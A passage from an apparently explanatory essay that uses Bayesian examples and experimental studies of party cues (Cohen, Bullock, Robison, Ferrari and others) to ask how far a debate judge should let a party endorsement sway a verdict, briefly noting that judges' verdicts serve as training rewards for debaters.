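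Many real legislators probably fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose that once the leader backs a bill, each of the four followers supports it 95% of the time if it is good and 80% of the time if it is poor, deciding separately. Each follower's support then contributes a ratio of about 1.19. Multiplying these four ratios by the leader's ratio of 2 gives odds of roughly 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the bill is good. According to Goldman, a second opinion can deserve extra weight if its holder reached it by a separate route, for example from different evidence, or heard the first person's reasons and looked for flaws in them. So Mara would learn more from knowing which legislators questioned the forecasts than from knowing how many voted yes.

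Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers should affect Mara's estimate in at least one case. If the four chose their leader because her forecasts about water had been good, their choice is evidence that she deserves a ratio higher than 2. Mara should count this evidence once, because it is about the leader, and not treat the four votes as four more studies of the bill.

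Votes alone rarely show which situation Mara is in. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, points out that legislators may support the same proposal as their peers because its features appeal to all of them, regardless of how their colleagues vote. Judges may not consider which situation they are in. Yousif et al. (2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when many reports drew on one primary source as when they drew on many. A judge with this habit would treat "Harbour, its leader and all its committee members back the bill" as many independent endorsements, when it may describe a single decision.

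### When the arguments already explain the endorsement

A judge can also count the same evidence twice when an argument and an endorsement both rest on it. Suppose Harbour commissioned a forecast of what poor households would pay, and backs the bill only because the forecast was favourable. Forecasts of this type are favourable for 80% of good bills and 40% of poor ones. Alice shows Mara the forecast, which doubles Mara's odds that the bill is good and moves her from 50% to 67%. Alice then mentions the endorsement. Mara would be wrong to double her odds again and move to 80%, because Harbour would have backed any bill with this forecast, whether good or poor. The endorsement's likelihood ratio is now 1, so she should stay at 67%.

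Statisticians call this *screening off*. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains it with a garden sprinkler that runs only at night. Learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely, but not for somebody who already knows that the sprinkler is running, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, if a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. A listener who fully understands the arguments therefore learns little more from the experts' belief.

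An endorsement matters most to a judge who has heard none of the party's reasons for it. A judge in a debate is more likely to hear those reasons than a voter in an election campaign, since Alice can set them out in the next paragraph.

An endorsement can carry just as little weight when the party gave it for a bad reason. If Harbour backed the bill as a favour to the pipe-repair company, it would have done so even if poor households stood to lose. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that people followed a party's endorsement much less when they also received information suggesting that lobbying or campaign donors were behind it.

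Screening off is rarely complete, because Mara hears only part of what the party knows. Yudkowsky accepts that good authorities are more likely to know of any contrary evidence, and that judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. Goldman adds that a novice may understand a claim but be unable to check it, as with Bob's figures from another town. So the opinion of a committee that spent a month on the question still has some value. Harbour might, for instance, be 1.2 times as likely to back a good bill as a poor one, even when both have the same forecast. The endorsement would then raise Mara's probability that the bill is good from 67% to 71%.

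Mara also has reason to keep giving the endorsement some weight because it can affect how the bill is implemented. The bill's benefits depend partly on whether the utility spends the extra revenue on pipes. If Harbour will appoint the utility's board, the party's support makes the board more likely to follow the plan and the next budget less likely to divert the money. The endorsement can therefore matter even if Mara understands every provision.

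### What the endorsement is evidence for

The endorsement can have a different likelihood ratio for each claim Mara might infer from it. Harbour's members have no special skill in predicting how people respond to prices, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the new price will keep the reservoir from running dry. If they would back the bill 60% of the time when the price would work and 50% of the time when it wouldn't, their endorsement should raise Mara's probability that it will work from 50% to only about 55%.

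Whether the bill suits Mara's values is a separate question. It may lower charges for small households and raise them for large ones, and someone has to decide whether that trade is acceptable. If a party usually makes such trades as she would, its endorsement can give her much stronger evidence on this question. The same endorsement should move an Orchard voter with opposite priorities the other way. On the reservoir, however, the two voters should move in the same direction if they agree about how well the party forecasts. A judge who becomes more confident about water levels only because her own party took a position may be treating a sign of shared values as evidence about the reservoir.

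If Harbour has most of the seats, its support is also excellent evidence that the bill will pass, and a judge might be justified in raising her estimate of its chances from 50% to 95%. But the debate is about whether the legislature *should* pass the bill, so she should not carry the 95% over to her verdict.

### What the sums leave out

Mara still has to decide what to do with the probability Bayes' rule gives her. If wrongly passing the bill would do twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, she should support it only above 67%, and an endorsement that brings her exactly there leaves her undecided. If she started at 50% partly because she knew it was a Harbour bill, she has already used some of the evidence in Harbour's endorsement and should not count it again. The calculations above also don't account for a debater having chosen which endorsement to report.

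The greatest difficulty is finding the percentages. Mara can look up how often Harbour backs bills, but she needs separate rates for bills she would favour with full information and bills she would not. Suppose half of all bills are good and Harbour backs 60% overall. If it backs 80% of good bills and 40% of bad ones, an endorsement would raise her confidence that a bill is good from 50% to 67%. But the overall figure is also consistent with rates of 65% and 55%, which would raise her confidence only to 54%, or 60% and 60%, which would not change it. Knight and Chiang checked their results using newspapers' endorsements in past elections, but those records also show only how often a paper endorsed each side. They linked endorsements to candidates' quality through a model that relied on assumptions about the information papers receive.

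Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts, since a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Mara could likewise check whether poor households' bills rose after an earlier water reform that Harbour supported. She would find it harder to learn what would have happened without the reform, and a bill that failed has no results to examine. Her sample is also small. A party that truly backs 80% of good bills and 40% of poor ones could easily back seven out of ten good bills and five out of ten poor ones, or nine and three. The true ratio is 2, but the first record gives 1.4 and the second gives 3.

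Researchers also have trouble measuring these quantities. Hill (2017) notes in *Learning Together Slowly* that no earlier study of how voters learn political facts had fully measured the inputs to Bayes' rule, which left the size of voters' bias uncertain.

The percentages may also change once people start relying on them. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. Sometimes she does best to exclude the aligned adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. What an adviser says can thus depend on who else is advising. If judges began to give cross-party support a ratio of 6, parties would have a reason to trade endorsements, and the ratio would fall.

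Mara can still try a range of likelihood ratios. If the arguments have left her at 10%, a ratio of 1.2 raises her to 12% and a ratio of 3 to 25%, so she sides with Bob either way. If they have left her at 30%, the same ratios raise her to 34% and 56%, so her verdict depends on which ratio is right, and she has no good way to find that out.

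## The case that endorsements displace judgment

Suppose an amendment removes the low price on the first ten cubic metres of water, the part of the bill that protects poor households, and Harbour still backs the bill. If Mara has read both versions and sides with Alice as readily as before, she has relied on the endorsement instead of policy content that she knew and could have used. This is *displacement*, and critics of party endorsements think it happens often.

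1. When people know their party's position on a proposal, the proposal's content stops affecting their opinion of it.
2. They do not notice this, and believe that they judged the content.
3. Their verdict is therefore no longer their own in the sense that debate needs, because it does not respond to arguments about the proposal.

An endorsement can change someone's mind without displacing anything. Bayes' rule tells Mara to become more confident when Harbour backs the bill, and she can do that while still caring what the bill contains. To detect displacement, an experimenter has to measure how much the content matters with and without the endorsement. Let *A*(*content*, *position*) be people's average support for a plan, given its content and what they know of their party's position. When they know nothing of the party's position, content makes a difference of

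*A*(generous, none) − *A*(harsh, none).

When the party backs the plan, content makes a difference of

*A*(generous, backed) − *A*(harsh, backed).

If the two differences are equal, people have simply added the endorsement to their view of the content. If the second is smaller, the endorsement has displaced some of the content's influence. If the second is zero, the endorsement has displaced all of that influence.

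### Two welfare plans with the parties reversed

The best evidence for the first premise is Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). For Study 1, he recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with firm party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. He told them they were taking part in a study of memory and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan.

Half of the participants read about a generous plan. It paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and added full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The others read about a harsh plan, which paid $250 a month, covered only part of a family's medical insurance and stopped for good after eighteen months. No American programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Participants also read either that 95% of Democrats and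 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, or the reverse, along with a quote from a politician on each side.

On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. When Cohen averaged over the parties' positions, liberals favoured the generous plan no more than conservatives did. He concluded that the party's position had reduced the persuasive effect of the content "to nil".

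The averages for each version of the report show something more complicated.

| Students | Their party's position | Generous plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Supports the plan | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals | Opposes the plan | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives | Supports the plan | 6.13 | 4.86 |
| Conservatives | Opposes the plan | 2.38 | 3.00 |

When their own party opposed the plan, students still preferred the version that suited their ideology. Liberals rated the generous plan 1.20 points above the harsh one, and conservatives rated the harsh plan 0.62 points above the generous one. When their own party supported the plan, both groups preferred the other version. These opposite preferences nearly cancel out, so the content seems to have no effect on average.

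Cohen describes an effect he had not predicted, in which a plan gained support when its backers went against their party's usual position. With Republicans in favour, students of both kinds together rated the generous plan at 4.94 and the harsh one at 3.70. With Democrats in favour, they rated the harsh plan at 4.59 and the generous one at 3.88, though this second difference was only marginally significant. He suggests that people may prefer moderates to extremists, may read a surprising message more carefully, or may trust a speaker who goes against an expected bias. The last explanation matches Calvert's reasoning that biased advisers are most informative when their recommendations are unexpected. All three explanations require the students to have taken in what the plan said, because otherwise the endorsement could not have surprised them. The individual averages are imprecise, though,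 because there were only about nine students for each version of the report.

### What the reversals can show

Study 1 had no group that read the plan without a party position, so Cohen added one in the next two studies. Among the 54 liberal students in Study 2, those who saw no party position preferred the generous plan, scoring it 4.75 and the harsh plan 3.31. Among those who saw one, the harsh plan scored 5.00 with Democratic support and the generous plan scored 3.20 with Republican support. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the rest did.

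In Study 3, Cohen showed 31 conservative students both plans side by side. He wanted to rule out the possibility that a liberal who read only about a Democratic plan to pay $250 would assume that Republicans wanted to pay even less. Without party positions, students preferred the harsh plan, by 4.71 to 3.00. When the report said that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one, students preferred the generous plan, by 5.00 to 3.57.

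Both reversals show that a party's position can outweigh content that people otherwise care about. They do not show that the content lost its influence, because Cohen always paired the generous plan with Republican support and the harsh plan with Democratic support. In Study 2, liberals who saw no party position favored the generous plan by 1.44 points, while those who saw the parties' positions favored the harsh plan by 1.80 points. A party effect of 3.24 points would explain this reversal if content still had its full effect, and a party effect of 1.80 points would explain it if content had none. The party effect for liberals in Study 1 was 2.31 points. If it was the same size in Study 2, the effect of content fell from 1.44 points to 0.51, or about a third of its original size. This comparison across two small studies is rough, but it suggests that the party's position displaced much,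 but not all, of the content's influence.

Students might also have responded to the politicians' quoted arguments instead of their party. To test this, Cohen ran another experiment in which 29 liberals read about the generous plan. Some were also told what percentage of each party supported it, but saw no quotations, which is close to the bare statement that Alice makes to Mara. Support averaged 5.20 among students who saw no party position and 4.07 among those who learned that Democrats opposed the plan. Their party's opposition was enough to reduce their support to indifference.

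### Content and party positions compared

In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock also compared the effects of party positions and policy content by varying both in experiments. Policy content affected people's attitudes at least as much as party positions did, and knowing where the parties stood did not make people think less about the policy.

Bullock also reviewed earlier experiments and compared them by expressing each effect as a percentage of its scale, so that a shift of one category on a five-category scale counts as 25%. By the same conversion, party support rather than opposition moved the students in Cohen's Study 1 by an average of about 43%. The effect in Cohen's experiment without quotations was about 19%, but that experiment compared party opposition with no party position. In Study 2, generous rather than harsh content moved liberals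 who saw no party position by 24%.

These experiments often used invented proposals, but Boudreau and MacKenzie's *Informing the Electorate?* (2014) used real ballot initiatives during a real campaign. Participants received party positions, policy information, both or neither. Those who received both moved away from their party's position when the information gave them a compelling reason to. This contradicts the claim that partisans follow their party blindly, although it doesn't show whether they moved as far as they should have.

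Four years later the same researchers found a case in which party positions did largely prevail over conflicting information. For *Wanting What Is Fair* (2018), Boudreau and MacKenzie surveyed 1,000 Californians about two taxes due to go before voters that autumn. One was an extra income tax on people earning more than $250,000 a year, and the other was a small increase in the sales tax, which takes a larger share of poor people's incomes. The Democratic Party supported both and the Republican Party opposed both. Everyone read a short description with an argument for and against each tax. Some also saw graphs of the growing income gap between rich and poor Californians, which gave them a reason to favour the income tax and oppose the sales tax. The table shows the percentage who supported the tax on which the graphs conflicted with their party's position, which was the sales tax for Democrats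 and the income tax for Republicans.

| Respondents and tax | Description only | Party positions | Inequality graphs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans on the income tax | 26 | 24 | 40 | 29 |
| Democrats on the sales tax | 67 | 66 | 55 | 71 |

This design directly tests for displacement. The graphs raised Republican support for the income tax by 14 percentage points when people saw them without party positions, but by only 5, from 24% to 29%, when people saw both. Among Democrats, the graphs alone lowered support for the sales tax by 12 points. When Democrats also saw the party positions, support was 5 points higher with the graphs than without them. The party positions alone changed almost nothing, apparently because most people already agreed with their party. Reminding them of its position still cancelled most or all of the graphs' effect.

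Republicans who thought the poor had less income than they should were an exception. Their support for the income tax rose from 27% to 50% when they saw the graphs, and was still 45% when they also saw the party positions. Democrats with the same belief followed their party. The graphs reduced their support for the sales tax from 62% to 50%, but it rose to 72% when they also saw the party positions. Boudreau and MacKenzie suggest that these Democrats may have treated their party as a sign of equality, and may also have connected the graphs to the party's argument that the tax would prevent cuts to health and welfare programmes.

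The graphs described inequality in California but did not explain how either tax would affect it. Respondents had to work that out themselves, and may have relied on their party's position to do so. A debater who shows what a bill would cost a particular household leaves listeners less to infer from their party's position. The lack of such an explanation in the graphs might account for some of the difference from Bullock's result, since he varied the content of the policy itself.

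### A president on both sides

Cohen had to invent cases in which a party went against its own ideology, because real ones are rare. Donald Trump provided some by making both liberal and conservative statements about policy. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used real statements of both kinds to test whether Republicans would follow him in either direction. According to the BYU News article *Does political party trump ideology*, many people became more supportive of a policy when they learned Trump supported it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

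The people most likely to follow Trump were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of him and self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates people more than ideological principle, and they doubt that many self-described conservatives hold conservative principles at all.

Their experiment shows that a leader can pull the same kind of voter towards opposite policies. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that endorsements lead people to the judgment they would reach with full information, because at most one of two opposite positions can match that judgment for any one voter. The experiment is weaker evidence that policy content stops mattering. Endorsements can raise conservatives' support for both a conservative policy and a liberal one by ten points while conservatives still prefer the conservative policy by a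 wide margin. Trump is also one leader with an unusually personal following, and "the president supports this" may affect people differently from "the party's committee members voted for this".

Respondents' knowledge affected how much they followed party cues in Barber and Pope's study but not in Cohen's. This may be because Cohen studied only students with strong views, and asked them to rate their own knowledge of welfare instead of testing it. Caring about an issue may also weaken the effect of party cues. In the two-wave survey experiment *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, party cues were less likely to move people on issues they had earlier called important, particularly when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. But Cohen's students followed their parties even though they all felt strongly about welfare.

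Taken literally, the first premise is false. Content affected opinion in Bullock's experiments, in the 2014 study of ballot initiatives, and probably in Cohen's Study 1. The California tax experiment supports the weaker claim that a party's position can remove most of the influence of information that would otherwise have changed people's minds.

### Less thinking or different thinking

Dual-process theory is one explanation for displacement. In this theory, people process a message either systematically, by weighing the arguments for and against, or heuristically, by applying a simple rule such as "I should follow my party". Heuristic processing takes less effort, and people have limited time and attention, so they tend to use it unless something motivates them to do more. If this is right, an endorsement displaces content because people stop examining the content, and they should recover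 their own judgment if somebody makes them think harder.

Theories of *motivated reasoning* predict that people work to defend the view they already hold. A Republican who sees evidence against the party's position should spend extra time looking for faults in it. Boudreau and MacKenzie used response times to compare this explanation with the idea that people use the party as a shortcut. Republicans took 34.3 seconds to give an opinion on the income tax after seeing the graphs alone, and 31.4 seconds when they also read the party positions. Democrats took 25.0 and 22.2 seconds on the sales tax. Neither difference was statistically significant, but people composing counterarguments should have taken longer. Boudreau and MacKenzie think the shortcut explanation is more likely.

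Cohen's students, by contrast, did not read less carefully when they knew their party's position. In Study 3, those who saw party positions rated their care at 6.29 out of 7, compared with 5.85 among those who did not, and both groups remembered about ten details. However, Cohen acknowledges that students who expected a memory test had little opportunity to skim. A debate judge who has to write a reasoned verdict is in a similar position, so Cohen's results may be a better guide to such judges than to ordinary voters.

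Party positions changed what students thought the policy was. In Study 4, Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a government programme that offered poor people job training and guaranteed work. Some copies also listed the parties' positions, with Democrats opposed and Republicans in favour. Average support was 4.97 among students who saw no party positions and 3.67 among those who did. The students also wrote editorials that they believed would help inform real policy. Of those who saw no party positions, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who saw them wrote against it.

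The report left open how good the jobs would be, and students tended to describe the programme more harshly when they knew that Democrats opposed it. Of the editorials by students who saw no party position, 16% presented the programme as mostly harsh, for example by describing the work as menial, compared with 54% of those by students who knew of the opposition. Students who saw no party position also gave about equal weight to personal responsibility and humanitarian help, while those who knew of the opposition put humanitarian help first, which made a programme with compulsory work look worse.

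The effect of the party's position disappeared when Cohen statistically controlled for how conservative the programme seemed to the students, what they thought about it and which values they stressed. He takes this as evidence that the party changed the students' opinions by changing how they saw the programme. But the analysis cannot rule out that the students adopted the party's view first and then described the programme in a way that justified it. Whether filling gaps in this way is a sensible inference or a show of loyalty depends on why people follow a cue, which other experiments address.

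Mara could fill gaps in the water bill too. The bill says extra revenue would go towards repairing pipes. A Harbour voter who knows that Harbour supports the bill might picture urgent repairs to leaking mains, but if Harbour opposed it, the same voter might picture inflated contracts. Bob can limit this by telling Mara which pipes the utility would repair and at what price.

However, more precise content did not always help. Cohen also varied the arguments in the Study 4 reports. Some appealed to attractive economic and ethical principles, and others cited scientific evidence that the programme worked. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme rated the appeals to principle as weak, but rated the scientific evidence as highly as other students did. Yet Cohen found no sign that the party's position influenced their support less when the report contained this evidence. They recognised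 a strong argument but seem to have given it little weight. The groups were so small that he could have missed a moderate difference, but this is the closest his studies come to displacement in its full sense.

### Information helps more than effort

According to dual-process theory, people might rely on their party either when they lack information or when they do not think hard enough, and each cause has a different possible remedy. Earlier studies had trouble separating these causes because people who know a lot about a policy may also enjoy thinking about it. Comparing them with everyone else does not show which trait matters.

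In two large experiments with American adults, Tappin and McKay gave some participants factual details about policies and had others answer under conditions that demanded more mental effort. The policy details weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking on its own did not.

This finding counts against the idea that people follow endorsements mainly because they are lazy. Mara, the judge, learns nothing new by thinking for another ten minutes about "The Harbour Party backs this bill", but if Bob uses that time to explain what the bill would charge a family of six, she can weigh that against the endorsement. The finding is also consistent with a rational judge, who should give an endorsement less weight as she learns the arguments behind it. It is not evidence against effort that produces new information, such as checking a debater's source.

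The type of detail probably matters. In a study its researchers summarised on the London School of Economics blog site (LSE, 2019), Democrats choosing between sales and income taxes followed their party until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Republicans did the same on a preschool policy until they learned which groups and values it favoured. The researchers concluded that people pay at least as much attention to policy details as to party cues when they can see whom a policy helps or hurts. For Mara, the effect on poor households is that kind of detail.

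But such a detail can also work as a second party cue. When a Democrat learns that a tax hits the poor hardest, she may judge it by her own values or infer that Democrats are supposed to oppose it. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a research funder's account of Tappin and McKay's experiments, says that some people may use policy details to make an informed choice, while others look for new signals of what their social group favours. The size of the effect also varied from issue to issue. So a weaker party effect shows that people responded to the details, but it does not prove that they reached the judgment they would have made with full information.

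### Do people notice?

Cohen asked his students to rate how much various factors had contributed to their opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Study 1 they rated the details of the plan at 5.71 and their philosophy of government at 5.88, but what the typical Democrat or Republican believed at only 3.25. That was the lowest of the four ratings, just below the one for their experience with people on welfare.

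The low rating might reflect embarrassment or the unflattering word "typical", so Cohen changed the wording in later studies. In the experiment without quotations, he also had students seal their anonymous answers in envelopes and drop them in a box. They still rated the party's influence low. He then compared students who knew the party's position with students who did not, since only the first group could have followed it.

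| Experiment | Party's influence, position unknown | Party's influence, position known |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 2.91 | 3.46 |
| Percentages only | 2.87 | 3.43 |
| Study 3 | 2.85 | 3.36 |
| Study 4 | 3.17 | 3.69 |

In all four experiments, students rated their party's influence about half a point higher when they knew its position. None of these differences is statistically significant, and Cohen reads them as showing little or no awareness. But their consistency suggests that students noticed some influence and that each experiment was too small to detect it. Students still rated the party's influence well below that of the details, even where the party's position had reversed their preference.

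Students saw much more party influence on others than on themselves. In Study 4 they rated it at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme also rated the influence of its details on their own views higher than students who did not, at 6.00 compared with 5.19. If the party's position had changed how they understood those details, this answer was sincere and partly true, because they had thought about the details without realising how far the party had shaped their understanding.

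The second premise therefore holds up better than the first, although it rests on small groups of students describing their own thinking. People may still be able to learn to notice the influence of party cues. The University at Buffalo describes an experiment in which a warning about these cues changed some people's responses but not others'. After the warning, people were less confident that they could infer a policy's contents from the party that endorsed it. Cohen's students seem to have made that kind of inference in Study 4.

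### Why a debate needs more than the right verdict

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without another step. A verdict is right when it matches what the judge would decide with full information, however the judge reached it. If Harbour's position almost always matches what Mara would decide with full information, she could ignore the bill, follow Harbour without realising it, and still be right almost every time.

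Verdicts also serve as rewards in training, so they have to depend on how well the debaters argued. If Mara, the judge, sides with the Harbour party whatever the bill contains, Bob gains nothing by finding a real flaw in it, and Alice gains nothing by describing it accurately. This would be true even if Harbour were right about every bill. The damage would appear later, when developers used the same debaters on questions where no party had taken a position.

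Partial displacement weakens a debater's incentive to make good arguments but doesn't remove it. In the California experiment, showing the inequality graphs raised Republican support by 14 percentage points when the parties weren't mentioned and by 5 points when they were. If debate judges behaved similarly, a debater would keep about a third of the reward for a good argument after an opponent cited the party's position. Bullock's results suggest the loss could be smaller when the argument concerns the proposal itself.

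## Telling inference from loyalty

Mara's brother Ivo also usually votes Harbour, and he is judging the same debate in another room. When Alice writes that the Harbour Party backs the water bill, both raise their probability that the bill is good from 50% to 67%, and both side with Alice. Mara does so because she thinks Harbour is twice as likely to back a good bill as a poor one. Ivo has never thought about Harbour's record, but he would hate for the party to be wrong.

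Ivo's thinking fits theories of motivated reasoning, which distinguish between wanting to reach the right answer (an accuracy goal) and wanting to reach an answer one likes (a directional goal). For a partisan, the answer he likes is often whatever the party says. Ivo may be sincere, and may weigh every argument without noticing that he wants one side to win.

Adding a factor *m* to Bayes' rule, for the pull of what a judge wants to believe, makes it cover both of them:

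odds after the endorsement = odds before × likelihood ratio × *m*.

For Mara, the likelihood ratio is 2 and *m* is 1, and for Ivo the values are swapped. Another judge might combine a ratio of 1.25 with an *m* of 1.6 and also end at 67%. Someone who sees only the odds before and after can tell that the two factors multiply to 2, but not how large either is. Researchers call explanations like these *observationally equivalent*.

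Ivo could also give this verdict without believing it, because he enjoys siding with Harbour. Survey answers are an imprecise guide to what partisans believe. In *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, published by Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, John Bullock says that the gap between partisans' answers collapses when a survey slightly encourages people to say "I don't know". A debate judge who must name a winner can't give that answer.

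### Why a change of opinion proves little

In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, Bullock shows that partisans can hear the same news and fail to move closer together without being biased, because Bayes' rule does not require people to agree more as they learn. Observers often mistake this failure for bias. He concludes that disagreement among partisans is "never clear evidence of bias".

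In Lupia's formula, Mara was 82% confident in a speaker she thought 80% likely to be informed and 90% likely to share her interests. Suppose that speaker is Harbour, and its announcement is sincere. An Orchard voter who thinks Harbour is just as likely to be informed, but only 10% likely to share his interests, should be 18% confident that the bill is good for him. Both voters started at 50% and reached different conclusions without either making a mistake.

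Treating arguments unevenly does not prove bias either. *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) describes work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which people rated arguments for their own side as more persuasive, even when told to be objective, and worked harder to rebut the other side. This may well be bias, but anyone with good reason to believe something should expect arguments against it to contain mistakes. For example, a hydrologist who reads that the reservoir can never run dry will look for the error before she knows what it is.

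James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who sincerely want the truth about climate change can reach different conclusions because they find different sources credible. But loyalty may affect which sources they find credible. Ivo might find Harbour credible because he likes it, and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to a likelihood ratio that he had no good reason to accept. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that an experiment can settle the question only by changing what people want to believe, and that earlier experiments have not done this cleanly.

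Most experimenters have changed something else, choosing situations in which a judge like Mara and a judge like Ivo should react differently.

| Situation | A judge who infers | A judge who is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| The party had bad reasons for its position | Follows the party less, unless something else vouches for the bill | Follows as before, or explains the accusation away |
| Somebody warns that endorsements can mislead | Follows less | Follows as before |
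| The judge is paid for accuracy or must justify the verdict | Changes little | Follows less |
| The issue matters to the judge | Follows less, having learned more about the issue already | Follows at least as much |

### When lobbyists are behind the endorsement

Robison ran the lobbying experiments to test what happens when partisans doubt their party's reasons. In the first, 1,013 American partisans read about a plan to move air traffic control from a government agency to a private non-profit. In the next two, 1,582 and 2,460 partisans read about a plan to change a state's sales and income taxes. Some people read arguments from unnamed supporters and opponents. Others learned that their own party supported the plan and the other party opposed it. Another group also read that interests such as companies that stood to gain had lobbied the party or given its legislators money.

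Learning the party's position raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the lobbying story cut that effect roughly in half. In the first two experiments, some people read instead that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made them follow it more. Both results make sense if people treat an endorsement as information whose value depends on how the party arrived at it. The lobbying result also counts against pure loyalty, since people acting only from loyalty would have dismissed the accusation.

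However, the half that remained need not be loyalty, because Mara might doubt the accusation. Suppose she has no loyalty to Harbour, gives the accusation an even chance of being true, and assumes that a party under a lobbyist's influence would back the bill whatever its merits. She would then expect Harbour to back the bill 90% of the time if it is good and 70% if it is poor, so the endorsement would still raise her confidence that the bill is good from 50% to 56%, rather than to 67%.

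Other results are harder to explain by inference. People who use the party's position to judge a policy's value should worry less about lobbying when that position is typical of the party, or when the lobbyist is an ally. Yet the story reduced the party's influence whether or not the position was typical. It reduced the party's influence on Democrats by 5 points even when the lobbyists were labour unions. Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do, but the story reduced the party's influence on them by 12 points when the lobbyists were companies, compared with 8 when they were unions.

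The story also had little effect on how well people expected the policy to work. In the third experiment, the endorsement improved these expectations by 4 points without the story and by 3 points with it. People still rated their party's arguments above the opposing ones, though by a smaller margin. Many apparently followed the party less but expected its policy to work about as well as before.

Robison explains this with John Hibbing and John Alford's idea that people are *wary cooperators*. They are willing to go along with their group, but watch for leaders who take advantage of it, and may reject a decision that benefits them if they think the decision maker was selfish. A judge who reacts this way is neither inferring the bill's value nor being loyal. If Bob mentioned a donation, she might reject a bill that she would favour with full information. Robison acknowledges that wariness can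 lead people to the wrong decision.

A fourth experiment, in September 2020, reused the tax materials with about 1,000 people and did not reproduce the main result. The endorsement raised support by 12 points without the lobbying story and by 10 points with it, not a significant difference. The story still lowered people's opinion of the legislators' motives when they read it without the endorsement. Robison suggests, as one explanation, that the presidential campaign had made people more eager to defend their side. If so, the same voters might look like Mara at one time and like Ivo at another. Across all four experiments combined, the story still halved the endorsement's effect, from 8 points to 4.

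### When somebody warns the judge

Ferrari tested whether partisans rely less on endorsements after a warning. The experiment included 798 Americans and eight proposals, from a higher minimum wage to electronic filing for government agencies. For each proposal, participants were either shown no party positions or told that one party in Congress supported it and the other opposed it. Some had first read a warning that each party in Congress sometimes supports policies that many of its own voters would not support if they thought carefully.

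The table shows how the parties' positions changed partisans' support, in percentage points, and how much the warning altered that change.

| Voters | Party supporting the proposal | Change in support without the warning | Difference the warning made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Republicans | +30.4 | −13.8 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −26.0 | −4.0 |
| Democrats | Democrats | +5.2 | +0.5 |
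| Democrats | Republicans | −20.2 | +6.0 |

The warning removed almost half the effect of Republican support on Republicans. Only this difference is statistically significant, though the one for Democrats in the last row comes close. The warning had no detectable effect on people who saw no party positions, so it did not simply make everyone more negative. Supporters of both parties still followed their party to some degree, even though the warning had made them less confident about inferring a policy's contents from its endorsers.

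Ferrari leaves open why the warning worked only when Republicans supported the proposal. The warning's wording may be part of the reason. The message said that parties sometimes *support* policies their voters would not want, and did not mention parties opposing policies their voters would want. A Republican who took it as information had a reason to discount Republican support but not Republican opposition. Democrats had little room to show the same pattern, because about 85% of them supported the proposals before learning where the parties stood. This explanation fits three rows of the table but not the last, where Democrats seem to have discounted their party's opposition.

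The result for Republicans fits inference better than loyalty. But Ferrari cautions that the experiment was not designed to decide between them, since a warning might make people care more about accuracy without weakening their loyalty. Even if *m* stayed at 2, Ivo could lower his estimate if the warning made him read the bill and he found a flaw in it.

### When judges expect to justify themselves

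Bolsen, Druckman and Cook came closer to changing the motive itself in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014). They gave people a summary of a 2007 American energy law and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it on a 7-point scale. The experiment's fifteen versions varied what people learned about the parties' positions and what they expected to do afterwards. The researchers told some people they would have to justify their party affiliation, told others they would have to justify their opinion, and gave the rest no such instruction.

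*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human results before reporting that language models behaved differently. People who expected to defend their affiliation agreed with their party more than the control group, which had read the summary without any endorsement or instruction. Those who expected to defend their opinion of the law did not differ from the control group, so the endorsements had no detectable effect on them.

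This result is stronger evidence for loyalty than the lobbying and warning experiments provide. People read the same summary with the same endorsements, but their opinions depended on what they expected to defend. If they had been using the endorsement as their best guide to a sound opinion, they should not have stopped relying on it when asked for one.

A defender of inference could reply that the request made people study the summary, so they no longer needed a shortcut. This seems less likely given Tappin and McKay's finding that effort alone does not weaken party cues. A better reply is that people may leave out good evidence when it makes a poor justification. "My party backs it" can be a sensible reason for Mara to become more confident, but she may be embarrassed to write it down. Asking people to defend their affiliation has a similar flaw, because it suggests that agreeing with the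 party would look consistent.

Paying people for correct answers would help separate inference from loyalty. Lupia and McCubbins could do this with coin tosses, but nobody can do it when the question is whether a legislature should pass an energy law.

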